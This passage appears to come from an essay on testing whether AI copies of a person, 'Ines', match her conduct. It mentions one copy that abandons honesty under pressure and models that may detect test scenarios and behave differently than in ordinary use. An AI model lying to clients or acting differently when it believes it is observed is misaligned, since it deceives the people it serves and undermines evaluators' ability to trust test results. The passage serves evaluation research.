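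| A valued client | 85% | 86% | 15% |

A questionnaire that never mentions consequences covers only the top row, where the copies are identical. The second copy gives up honesty at the first sign of trouble. The first gives it up about as often as Ines does, which is a success for someone who wants a faithful copy, even though the copy sometimes lies. To check that it matches Ines, the researcher needs her letters as well as her answers, because she could be wrong about how she behaves when a client might leave.

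The copy also has to treat the situation as real. The students in Bostyn and colleagues' study were on average more than half convinced that the mice were safe, and a model may likewise respond to signs that a story is an exercise. Researchers can make the story more convincing, but a better check would be to compare the copy's behaviour in tests with the letters it sends on ordinary working days.
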